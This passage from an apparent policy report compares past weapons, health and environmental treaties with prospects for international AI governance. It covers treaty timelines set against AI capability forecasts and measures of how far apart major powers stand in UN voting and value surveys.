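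The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States could not confirm its suspicions because nobody had a right to inspect. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia suffered no penalty, and a plan for mutual visits with Britain and the United States collapsed within a few years.

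Negotiators in Geneva spent the late 1990s drafting a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, with declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and company secrets without catching determined cheats. The objection had some force, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. But inspections that catch only some cheats still make cheating harder, and without them the world has to wait for leaks and defectors to reveal violations.

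The complaints procedure is no substitute. Russia used it in 2022 to accuse the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, and only China voted with Russia in the Security Council. The Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin in Syria this way in 2013, but such investigations begin only after an attack, which may be too late for a pathogen that spreads around the world.

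### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are much less likely to threaten humanity's survival, but the treaty against them has the best inspection system of any weapons ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and the disarmament conference in Geneva finished negotiating a global convention in 1992. Members must declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, members had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

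The inspectors also visit private chemical plants. Industry helped design the rules, which let a company hide a trade secret if it can show another way that it isn't making weapons. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The United States and Russia negotiated the terms, the Security Council made them binding, and a joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria kept some of its weapons and went on using them. When UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in 2017.

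The next year OPCW members voted to let the organisation name the attackers itself. Russia opposed this but had no veto there, so the OPCW, a separate treaty body with majority voting, could continue work that the Council couldn't. The eventual punishment was small, with members suspending Syria's right to vote in the organisation in 2021.

### Resolution 1540

In 2004 the Security Council used its Chapter VII powers to make something close to world law. Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard dangerous materials, and to control exports. It was a response to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani weapons scientist who had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network. The United States drafted the resolution and settled the text with the other permanent members before the whole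 Council adopted it unanimously.

No treaty could have bound every state so quickly. A Council committee collects national reports and arranges help for governments that ask for it, but it has no inspectors and hasn't punished anyone for doing too little. Many countries have passed new laws, but no one can say whether these have prevented an attack.

The Council could use the same method for dangerous AI systems or the sale of synthetic DNA. It suits problems where one state's weak controls can endanger every other state. The permanent members share an interest in disarming terrorists, but they have much less interest in a resolution that restrains their own conduct. Other states may also object to fifteen governments making law for all 193 members.

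### Smallpox and the ozone layer

The World Health Organization (WHO) led the eradication of smallpox, a disease that killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the campaign in 1958, and D. A. Henderson, an American, ran its decisive phase from 1967. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and specialists. Local teams searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and independent commissions checked the results before WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

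Cheating on smallpox eradication was hardly a problem, because a country gained nothing by keeping the disease among its own people. But while Soviet vaccine was helping to eradicate smallpox, scientists in Soviet military laboratories were turning the virus into a weapon, and WHO had no authority to stop them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, brokered the deal with more reluctant Europeans. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members and pay into a fund that helps poorer countries switch to substitutes. They can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without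 new ratifications.

Scientists can measure the gases banned by the Montreal Protocol in the air, so they don't need access to factories to detect violations. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, were rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by around 2040.

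The Montreal Protocol is probably the UN's best result among these cases, but governments faced an easier problem than they do with AI. Companies could sell substitutes for the old refrigerants, so DuPont, the largest producer, came to support an international agreement. Governments also didn't fear that giving up those refrigerants would put them at a military disadvantage.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

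WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that come from studying them. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains.

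A ninth round of talks on the PABS annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Negotiators reported significant progress and plan three more sessions between January and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They hope to present the annex to WHO's assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They missed an earlier deadline to present it in May 2026.

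Developing and developed countries disagree about who has to trust whom. Developing countries would have to share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and they want enforceable contracts that give them some of the resulting medicines. Developed countries favour anonymous access to the sequences, which would make it impossible to know who owes anything in return, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access could also help somebody rebuild the pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that even the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential was still under discussion in September.

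The agreement does little to stop anyone from engineering a pathogen. It creates no laboratory inspectors or penalties, and the United States, which formally left WHO in January 2026, isn't taking part. At best it would help countries detect an outbreak and produce vaccines faster, which could still save many lives.

### Great-power bargains and UN machinery

In several of these cases, the great powers made the bargain, and a body linked to the UN gave it wide membership, inspectors and legitimacy.

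| Case | Who made the bargain | What UN-linked bodies added | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Nobody | A forum and majority support | There was no bargain to build on |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union | Wide membership and IAEA inspectors | Yes |
| New START | The United States and Russia | Nothing | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The United States and the Soviet Union | Wide membership, but no inspectors | Partly |
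| Chemical Weapons Convention | The superpowers, then a wider conference | Wide membership and OPCW inspectors | Yes |
| Resolution 1540 | The permanent members | Legal force, but no inspectors | Partly |
| Smallpox eradication | WHO's members, with both superpowers' support | Leadership and certification | Partly |
| Montreal Protocol | The United States, its allies and the UN Environment Programme | A broker and wide membership | Partly |
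| Pandemic Agreement | WHO's members without the United States | Leadership and a forum | No |

The pattern holds only loosely, and it fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention best. On smallpox and ozone, where states had little reason to fear losing power to a rival, UN bodies did much more than administer deals made by others. But no UN body has made a great power give up a weapon it wanted to keep. In 2017, 122 states at the UN adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state joined.

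A great-power bargain isn't enough by itself either. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty on a massive scale, and New START expired with nothing to replace it. The great powers may also have mostly given up weapons they no longer needed. Nixon could abandon biological weapons because he had nuclear missiles. If that is the main reason for the successes, they give little reason to expect similar restraint with AI, which governments expect to need more every year.

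These cases are too few to settle whether success depends on great-power backing, and they are not a random sample. Great powers backed all four of the clearest successes, which were the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol. But if only 70% of all successful agreements had such backing, four drawn at random would still all have it about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Including other cases, such as the 1997 landmine treaty, could also weaken the pattern. Middle powers and campaigners made that treaty outside the UN's usual disarmament talks and without the United States, Russia or China. It greatly reduced the use of mines, although several of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave it.

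The cases aren't independent, since the same two superpowers made most of the weapons deals. Historians also can't test how many countries would have built a bomb during the Cold War without the IAEA. Civilisation's survival is weak evidence that these arrangements worked, because nobody would be left to study them if one had failed badly enough to end civilisation.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

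*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) gives a common reason to doubt that an AI treaty could work like a nuclear one: atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while weaponised AI may be neither. This is only partly true of frontier AI. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of advanced chips and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, but running a finished copy takes far less equipment and is much easier to hide.

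Inspectors would therefore do better to start with the hardware. Hatz discusses work by Sastry and colleagues that compares advanced chips with uranium, since both are physical goods that few suppliers can provide. But chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. Inspectors can also notice when plutonium is missing from a store, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Counting the chips that trained a model can't stop it from spreading once its weights are public.

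Private development of AI need not prevent international inspection. The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors, and the OPCW's rules for protecting trade secrets could be a model for examining AI systems without revealing their weights. A larger difference from nuclear technology is who controls the knowledge. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas companies lead AI and will probably keep advancing it whatever governments do. Governments may therefore not know what their own companies have developed, which would leave them unable to disclose it to inspectors.

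Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper problem, which is that AI has no obvious point at which getting further ahead stops being useful. With nuclear weapons, once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more bombs add little to its security. If mutual vulnerability made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, AI rivals may never reach the stalemate that would make them want a similar deal. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think rivals could create a stalemate by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. But each side would have to find the other's projects in time, and a false alarm could start a war.

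People also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while the case that we could lose control of an AI system still rests partly on theory. A serious accident could change this, but it might not lead to international control. The Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, failed within eighteen months of Hiroshima.

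The comparison can still be useful. Hatz argues that governments can learn from nuclear history which mistakes to avoid and take a wider range of ideas seriously, even where they can't copy its institutions. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project that a country that leads in AI can't count on secrecy to give it a long head start for safety work. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

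Biological weapons are probably a closer comparison for AI systems that run on modest equipment, because the same tools have peaceful and hostile uses and small teams can work without leaving much for an inspector to find. Treaties on biological weapons have a much worse record.

The most useful lesson of 1946 may be that the order of concessions matters. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it makes one country's technological lead permanent. An American plan that first counted China's data centres and left the inspection of American laboratories for later would repeat the mistake Wallace saw in Baruch's plan.

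## How long it takes to build a global body

One argument against a new global body is that governments could not build it in time to deal with the technology, even if they agreed on fair terms. We can test this against how long earlier agreements took.

### Ten cases

An agreement usually goes through five stages. Somebody formally proposes it, governments start talks, they adopt a text, it enters into force (usually once enough of them have ratified it), and somebody carries out a first inspection or makes a first decision. The table dates these stages for eight treaties, one Security Council resolution and the Scientific Panel. Two of the treaties have not appeared earlier in this report. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions, and the High Seas Treaty protects marine life in waters that belong to no country.

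| Case | First formal proposal | Talks begin | Adoption | Entry into force | First inspection or decision | Years, proposal to force | Years, talks to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Oct 1943 | Aug 1944 | Jun 1945 | Oct 1945 | Jan 1946 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| IAEA | Dec 1953 | Mar 1954 | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | 1962 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1972 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
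| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1972 | Mar 1980 | Nov 1992 | Apr 1997 | Jun 1997 | 25.1 | 12.7 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Not yet | No inspection yet | 72.7 so far | 2.7 |
| Montreal Protocol | Apr 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | May 1989 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Nov 2020 | Feb 2022 | May 2025 | Not yet | None yet | 6.1 so far | 3.3 |
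| High Seas Treaty | Feb 2006 | Sep 2018 | Jun 2023 | Jan 2026 | First conference due by Jan 2027 | 19.9 | 4.8 |
| Resolution 1540 | Sep 2003 | Late 2003 | Apr 2004 | Apr 2004 | Jun 2004 | 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Scientific Panel | Sep 2024 | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | Jul 2026 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Choosing the start dates in the first column takes the most judgement. The count for the UN starts with the 1943 Moscow Declaration, in which China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States called for a general peace organisation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) gives 24 October 1945 as the day the Charter came into force, so the UN took two years. The count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts with an Irish proposal in 1958. If it started with the first American draft in 1965, the treaty would have taken 4.6 years instead of 11.4.

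The median time from first proposal to entry into force is about six years, and it could rise to 8.6 depending on how long the Pandemic Agreement takes. Leaving out the two unfinished treaties would cut the median to 4.7 years, but it would exclude them for being slow. The median is about nine years or more if the list either excludes Resolution 1540 and the Scientific Panel, which did not need ratification, or includes the Baruch Plan and the inspection protocol for biological weapons, which never took effect.

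The median time is much shorter when counted from the start of talks, at 2.6 years to adoption and four years to entry into force. So someone who thinks treaties take two or three years and someone who thinks they take nine may both be right, because they are measuring different periods.

A lot of the delay comes before negotiations begin. *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021) describes how Norway and Switzerland proposed a treaty on mercury in 2003. Talks began in 2010, and governments adopted the Minamata Convention in 2013. Discussions of the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons, began around 2000, but the intensive negotiations took place only in 2012 and 2013, according to testimony in Canada's parliament on openparliament.ca.

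Ratification can also stall a finished treaty. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

### Studies of negotiation length

Ten famous cases are a poor sample, but there are few larger studies. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, complained that systematic work was "seriously lacking" and assembled data on 170 negotiations to start filling the gap. As late as 2025, Onderco and Vignoli, in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, called theirs the first comprehensive study of how long states take to ratify multilateral disarmament treaties.

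The best evidence on how the number of parties affects negotiating time comes from trade. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* reports that 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009 took an average of 28 months from the announcement of talks to a deal. Talks took significantly longer when they involved more countries, especially countries from different regions. Global trade rounds lengthened from eight months in 1947, with 19 members, to 91 months for the Uruguay Round, which ended with 125 members.

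The number of members only partly explains why later rounds took longer. The Dillon Round of 1960 had 40 members and took ten months, while the round before it had 35 and took sixteen. Later rounds also covered harder subjects, which probably accounts for some of the extra time.

*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) finds that, across 168 agreements, when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks took longer on security but were shorter on other subjects. On this evidence, the UN should let states propose an AI weapons treaty and make the first proposal itself on subjects like scientific cooperation. The finding may be partly a selection effect, because great powers that already agree on a security treaty will propose it themselves, leaving the difficult ones to the organisations.

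Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group, gives a more optimistic count. It wanted a copyright treaty for disabled people and was answering an American claim that treaties take very long. All 16 of its examples, mostly on intellectual property, took less than four years to negotiate, and nine took less than two. But the group counted only successful negotiations, and few governments see copyright as a matter of military security. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers the wait after signature, which had a median of 1.86 years across 21 agreements mainly on other subjects. This is close to the year and a half for the ten cases above.

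### Why some agreements were fast

Negotiations can go faster with few parties. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in only ten days, and it entered into force that October. The Cuban missile crisis was recent, and they had Western drafts from the previous year to work from. They also left out the hardest issue, a ban on underground tests, because the Soviets and the Western powers couldn't agree on the inspections needed to detect such tests.

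A recent shock is most likely to produce a treaty quickly when a text and an institution already exist. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them, and the first was in force a month later. Chatham House credits this speed partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so its members could turn much of an existing text into law.

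States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it formally binds them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Syria did the same with the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, less than six weeks after the sarin attack. They could go so soon because they were already employed and equipped, and had a procedure to follow.

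The other common shortcut is to give an existing body a new task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points to the IAEA, which was eleven years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its mandate. It also reports that some people think AI treaties are infeasible in the short to medium term and would prefer to coordinate existing institutions. Resolution 1540 took seven months because the Security Council already had the power to bind every state, and only fifteen governments had to vote.

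A time limit might make a government more willing to sign, because it risks less if the deal turns out badly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites the American and Soviet START treaty of 1991, which ran for 15 years and let either side leave with six months' notice. But START took nine years to negotiate, starting in 1982.

The fast agreements, including Resolution 1540, the Montreal Protocol and the one that created the Scientific Panel, mostly avoided intrusive inspections. The agreement on Syria is the exception, but it used an inspectorate that existed before the emergency. Nothing in this history suggests that many rival states could agree on, staff and equip a new inspectorate within two years.

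### The pace of AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the whole period from 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

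Governments typically take 2.6 years to agree a text. In that time, the horizon would grow about 230-fold if it doubled every four months, or about 23-fold if it doubled every seven. Either way, the systems in use when a treaty is finished could be of a different kind from those that governments set out to negotiate about.

These figures have serious limits. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and by May it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Seven more doublings would bring the horizon to a full working year (about 2,000 hours) by mid-2028 at the faster rate or spring 2030 at the slower one. But nobody can currently check whether the trend is holding, and a longer horizon on tasks that are easy to score doesn't directly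 measure danger.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has said elsewhere that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to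 think 2050 is too late.

All of these forecasts are about capability, not the date of an existential catastrophe. A system could become dangerous well before it outperforms every professional, and one that outperforms them all could still remain under control.

### When "too late" is true

The table lists dates when a dangerous system might become possible. It shows how many of the ten earlier cases would have been in force by each date if governments had started work on them in December 2026.

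| Date of danger | Time available | In time, counting from first proposal | In time, counting from start of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | About 25 months | 3 of 10 | 3 or 4 of 10 |
| October 2032 | 70 months | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 2050 | 23 years | 7 or 8 of 10 | 8 or 9 of 10 |

Under the fast forecast, it is too late for a new treaty with inspectors. The three clear successes are the UN, Resolution 1540 and the Scientific Panel, none of which started with inspectors. The Montreal Protocol took almost exactly 25 months from its first session. The IAEA's statute took more than three years from the start of talks to enter into force, and the agency didn't inspect anything until 1962. A new AI agency would have to move several times faster than the IAEA did, on a subject that is changing much more quickly.

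Under the slow forecast, the claim is false, because even a treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention, 17 years from the start of talks to entry into force, would be ready with time to spare. In the middle case, the result depends on how soon talks begin. Existing proposals for an AI treaty save some time, but they will have little effect until an influential government adopts one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes several of these proposed institutions and still predicts that governments will debate them "over the years and decades to come".

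AI can draft, translate and compare diplomatic texts quickly, but legislatures still have to vote and leaders still have to decide whom they trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, doubts that even superintelligence would dramatically shorten the time needed for new treaties and institutions.

Whether a late treaty is useful also depends on whether the danger is a single event or a continuing one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force almost 25 years after Hiroshima, when five countries already had the bomb, but it still helped stop others from getting it. A late agreement on pathogens or on the misuse of AI could be useful in the same way. If the danger is one uncontrollable system, a treaty that takes effect a month after the event is useless.

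Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, gives another reason to expect AI talks to take longer than usual, which is that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The European Union's AI Act began as technical market regulation and nearly failed when heads of government started paying attention to AI and reopened what officials had settled. Talks on a global treaty could be reopened this way several times. Negotiators can partly guard against this by copying the Montreal Protocol, which lets members tighten limits by vote, but they would first have to agree on what to limit.

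### Waiting for a crisis

Leicht concludes that governments should prepare narrow proposals for leaders to use in an emergency. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped an arms race that had become too expensive, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Wilkinson and colleagues also want drafts ready for a crisis.

Although Chernobyl is the best case for this plan, COVID-19 is the best case against it. The official death toll passed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Assembly set up a negotiating body at a special session that ended on 1 December 2021 (O'Neill Institute, 2021). Five years later, no treaty is in force. At the September 2026 round, some delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

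Chatham House explains the difference by adding two conditions to shared harm and existing institutions: a clear cause, and someone with accepted authority to act. The WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it led to almost no international rules because no institution had jurisdiction.

An AI disaster could easily harm the major powers unequally and have a disputed cause. If an American company's model caused it, China would have someone to blame, and investigators might need data that the company and its government wanted to keep secret. The dispute could resemble the one over the origin of COVID-19. Attention can also fade. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that governments on several continents founded AI safety institutes around the 2023 Bletchley summit, and that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed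 theirs.

A crisis is also not always necessary. Kummer Peiry notes that governments negotiated the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms as a precaution, without scientific evidence of damage. No single shock prompted the High Seas Treaty either. Both are weaker precedents than they look, because neither required a great power to give up something it considered vital to its security.

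The more serious objection is that the first AI disaster may not be survivable. Every crisis that led to a treaty left governments standing, so we can't use history to estimate that risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a serious but survivable accident comes before an existential one, a 50% chance that it makes the major powers want a deal, and a 50% chance that they then finish in time. The plan would work 15% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the plan does need all three things to happen. Better preparation can raise the second and third probabilities, but only safety work before any crisis can do much to raise the first.

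In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that governments will already have failed if they wait for the first crisis before building serious institutions. They propose starting an international AI agency with a coalition of willing states and letting the United States and China join later. The agency could develop tests and collect incident reports without waiting years for unanimity, but it couldn't restrain the United States and China, where most frontier AI is built, until they joined.

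In practice the two camps want many of the same things now. Chatham House warns that if the world waits for a crisis without preparing, it may get badly designed rules that don't last. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 are a useful model for both sides. They were voluntary and little noticed, but they meant that the IAEA's members had something to vote on within five months of the Chernobyl explosion.

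## What the major blocs want and value

A draft treaty is useful in a crisis only if the major powers want what it contains. People who doubt that they do sometimes mean that the powers differ in their values (their ideas of what is good or right) and sometimes that they differ in their interests (what each stands to gain or lose from a particular arrangement). Governments with opposite values can share an interest, such as keeping their warships from colliding, and close allies can have opposed interests, as when they compete for the same export contract.

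### When a difference in values blocks a deal

Hardly any government wants humanity to die out, so differences in values can prevent an agreement on survival only indirectly, by making a rival's victory look almost as bad as extinction.

Suppose Washington rates a future led by the United States at 100, a future led by China at 40, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that an unrestrained AI race has a 30% chance of ending in extinction, and that if humanity survives, the United States has an 80% chance of leading. The race is then worth 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40), or 61.6. A deal that removes the risk but gives each country an even chance of leading is worth 70, so Washington should take it. But if Washington rates a future led by China at 0, no better than extinction, the race is worth 56 and the deal only 50.

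A deal that removed the risk and left the American lead intact would be better than the race for both the United States and China, however much they disliked each other. China might still hold out for better terms.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that whether a government finds a deal attractive depends, among other things, on its values, how likely it thinks it is to win, and whether it believes in the danger at all.

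### Voting in the General Assembly

Researchers usually measure how far apart governments are by comparing their votes in the General Assembly. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten developed the best-known version in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). It gives each country a position on a line, called its ideal point, and measures the distance between countries' positions.

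The method estimates countries' ideal points by finding the positions on the line that best fit all the real votes. It assumes that a country's support for a resolution equals βθ plus a random element, where θ is the country's ideal point and β measures how sharply the resolution separates the two ends of the line. A country votes yes if its support is above one cut-off, votes no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. For example, if β is −1 and the cut-offs are −1 and −2, a country at 2.2 votes no about 58% of the time and yes about 12%, while a country at 0.1 votes yes about 82% of the time.

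Some resolutions come back almost every year, so countries' positions on them can be compared over time. A country that switches from yes to no on an unchanged text has probably changed its position, but a switch on a new text may only reflect the new wording.

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) re-estimated these positions using votes up to the 2025 session, to compare states with four AI models that voted on the same texts. The distances in the table are averages for 2001 to 2025, calculated from those results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 averages −0.17 and is 2.41 away from the United States, which puts the United States at 2.24. The figures for the other three models also put it at 2.24.

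| Pair | Average distance, 2001–2025 |
|---|---|
| United States and China | At least 2.7 |
| United States and Russia | 2.2 |
| United States and the average country | 2.2 |
| United States and France | Between 1.1 and 1.9 |
| France and Russia | Between 0.3 and 1.1 |

The figure for China assumes that GPT-5 was always between China and the United States. France stands in for the European Union (EU), which has no vote of its own. Most UN members are developing countries, so the average country represents them fairly well, though it is probably a little too close to the United States. For comparison, *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) reports that distances in the original data run from 0 to about 5.4, although the two scales may not match exactly.

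The United States is the outlier in General Assembly voting. Russia is close to the average country, and France is at best about as close to the United States as to Russia. Since 1946 the Assembly has adopted 5,555 resolutions by split votes, and on 2,104 of them (38%) the United States voted no while China and Russia or the Soviet Union voted yes. China supported 84.8% of the 5,555, much like Brazil (87.5%) and India (82.6%). The United States accounts for so much of the gap that these distances alone don't show that the world has split into rival blocs.

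Votes are also a poor guide to values, because a state may share a resolution's goal but object to other parts of the text. In December 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, and the United States voted against it. The text also covered trade, technology transfer and the legal duties of states, and the United States has long objected to creating such duties. Similarly, 50 states opposed a 2024 resolution against an arms race in space. That resolution also welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia.

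Votes don't show which countries a state relies on for security either. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026), which groups countries by their votes on different subjects, finds that the Gulf states vote much as China does, although several of them have close military ties with the United States. Voting data also leave out most of the agreement at the UN, because the General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote.

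### The first split over AI

For the same reason, ideal points reflect almost nothing about AI. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, an American one on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build up their AI. The Chinese text had the support of 140 states, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), and the United States was one of them.

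That consensus has since broken down. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, put the abstentions at 42. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

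The draft was moderate. It leaves out military AI, calls for respect for human rights and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. According to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), it also supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly had created both by consensus only 15 months earlier, and the European Union backs them too. Much of the opposition was therefore probably to Russia as the author, or to particular wording, rather than to the general aims.

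### What value surveys show

The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used it for *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which covers 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They found that values have moved apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, but neighbouring countries have become more alike. The divergence is greatest on tolerance and self-expression, which include attitudes to homosexuality, divorce and obedience in children.

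This is much better evidence for Chatham House's claim of "increasingly divergent values" than Chatham House offered, but these are not the values that matter for a treaty on AI or pathogens. Two countries that disagree completely about divorce can both want to stop a pandemic, and such a treaty wouldn't require either to change its family law.

The survey's best-known summary is a map by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. China is more secular than the United States, which is unusually religious for a rich country, and Americans put more weight on self-expression. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans and Europeans preferred safety to innovation in AI much more strongly than Chinese respondents did, which suggests that a public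 more concerned with security does not necessarily want stricter rules for AI.

The survey data that Jackson and Medvedev used cover people's worries about war and their views of science and technology in general, but not their views on frontier AI or human extinction. Value differences could still make a deal harder. A public that sees the rival's political system as evil will tolerate more risk to beat it, as the American government did in the example where it rated a future led by China at 0. Neither the survey nor the UN votes measure how many people feel that strongly.

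### The United States

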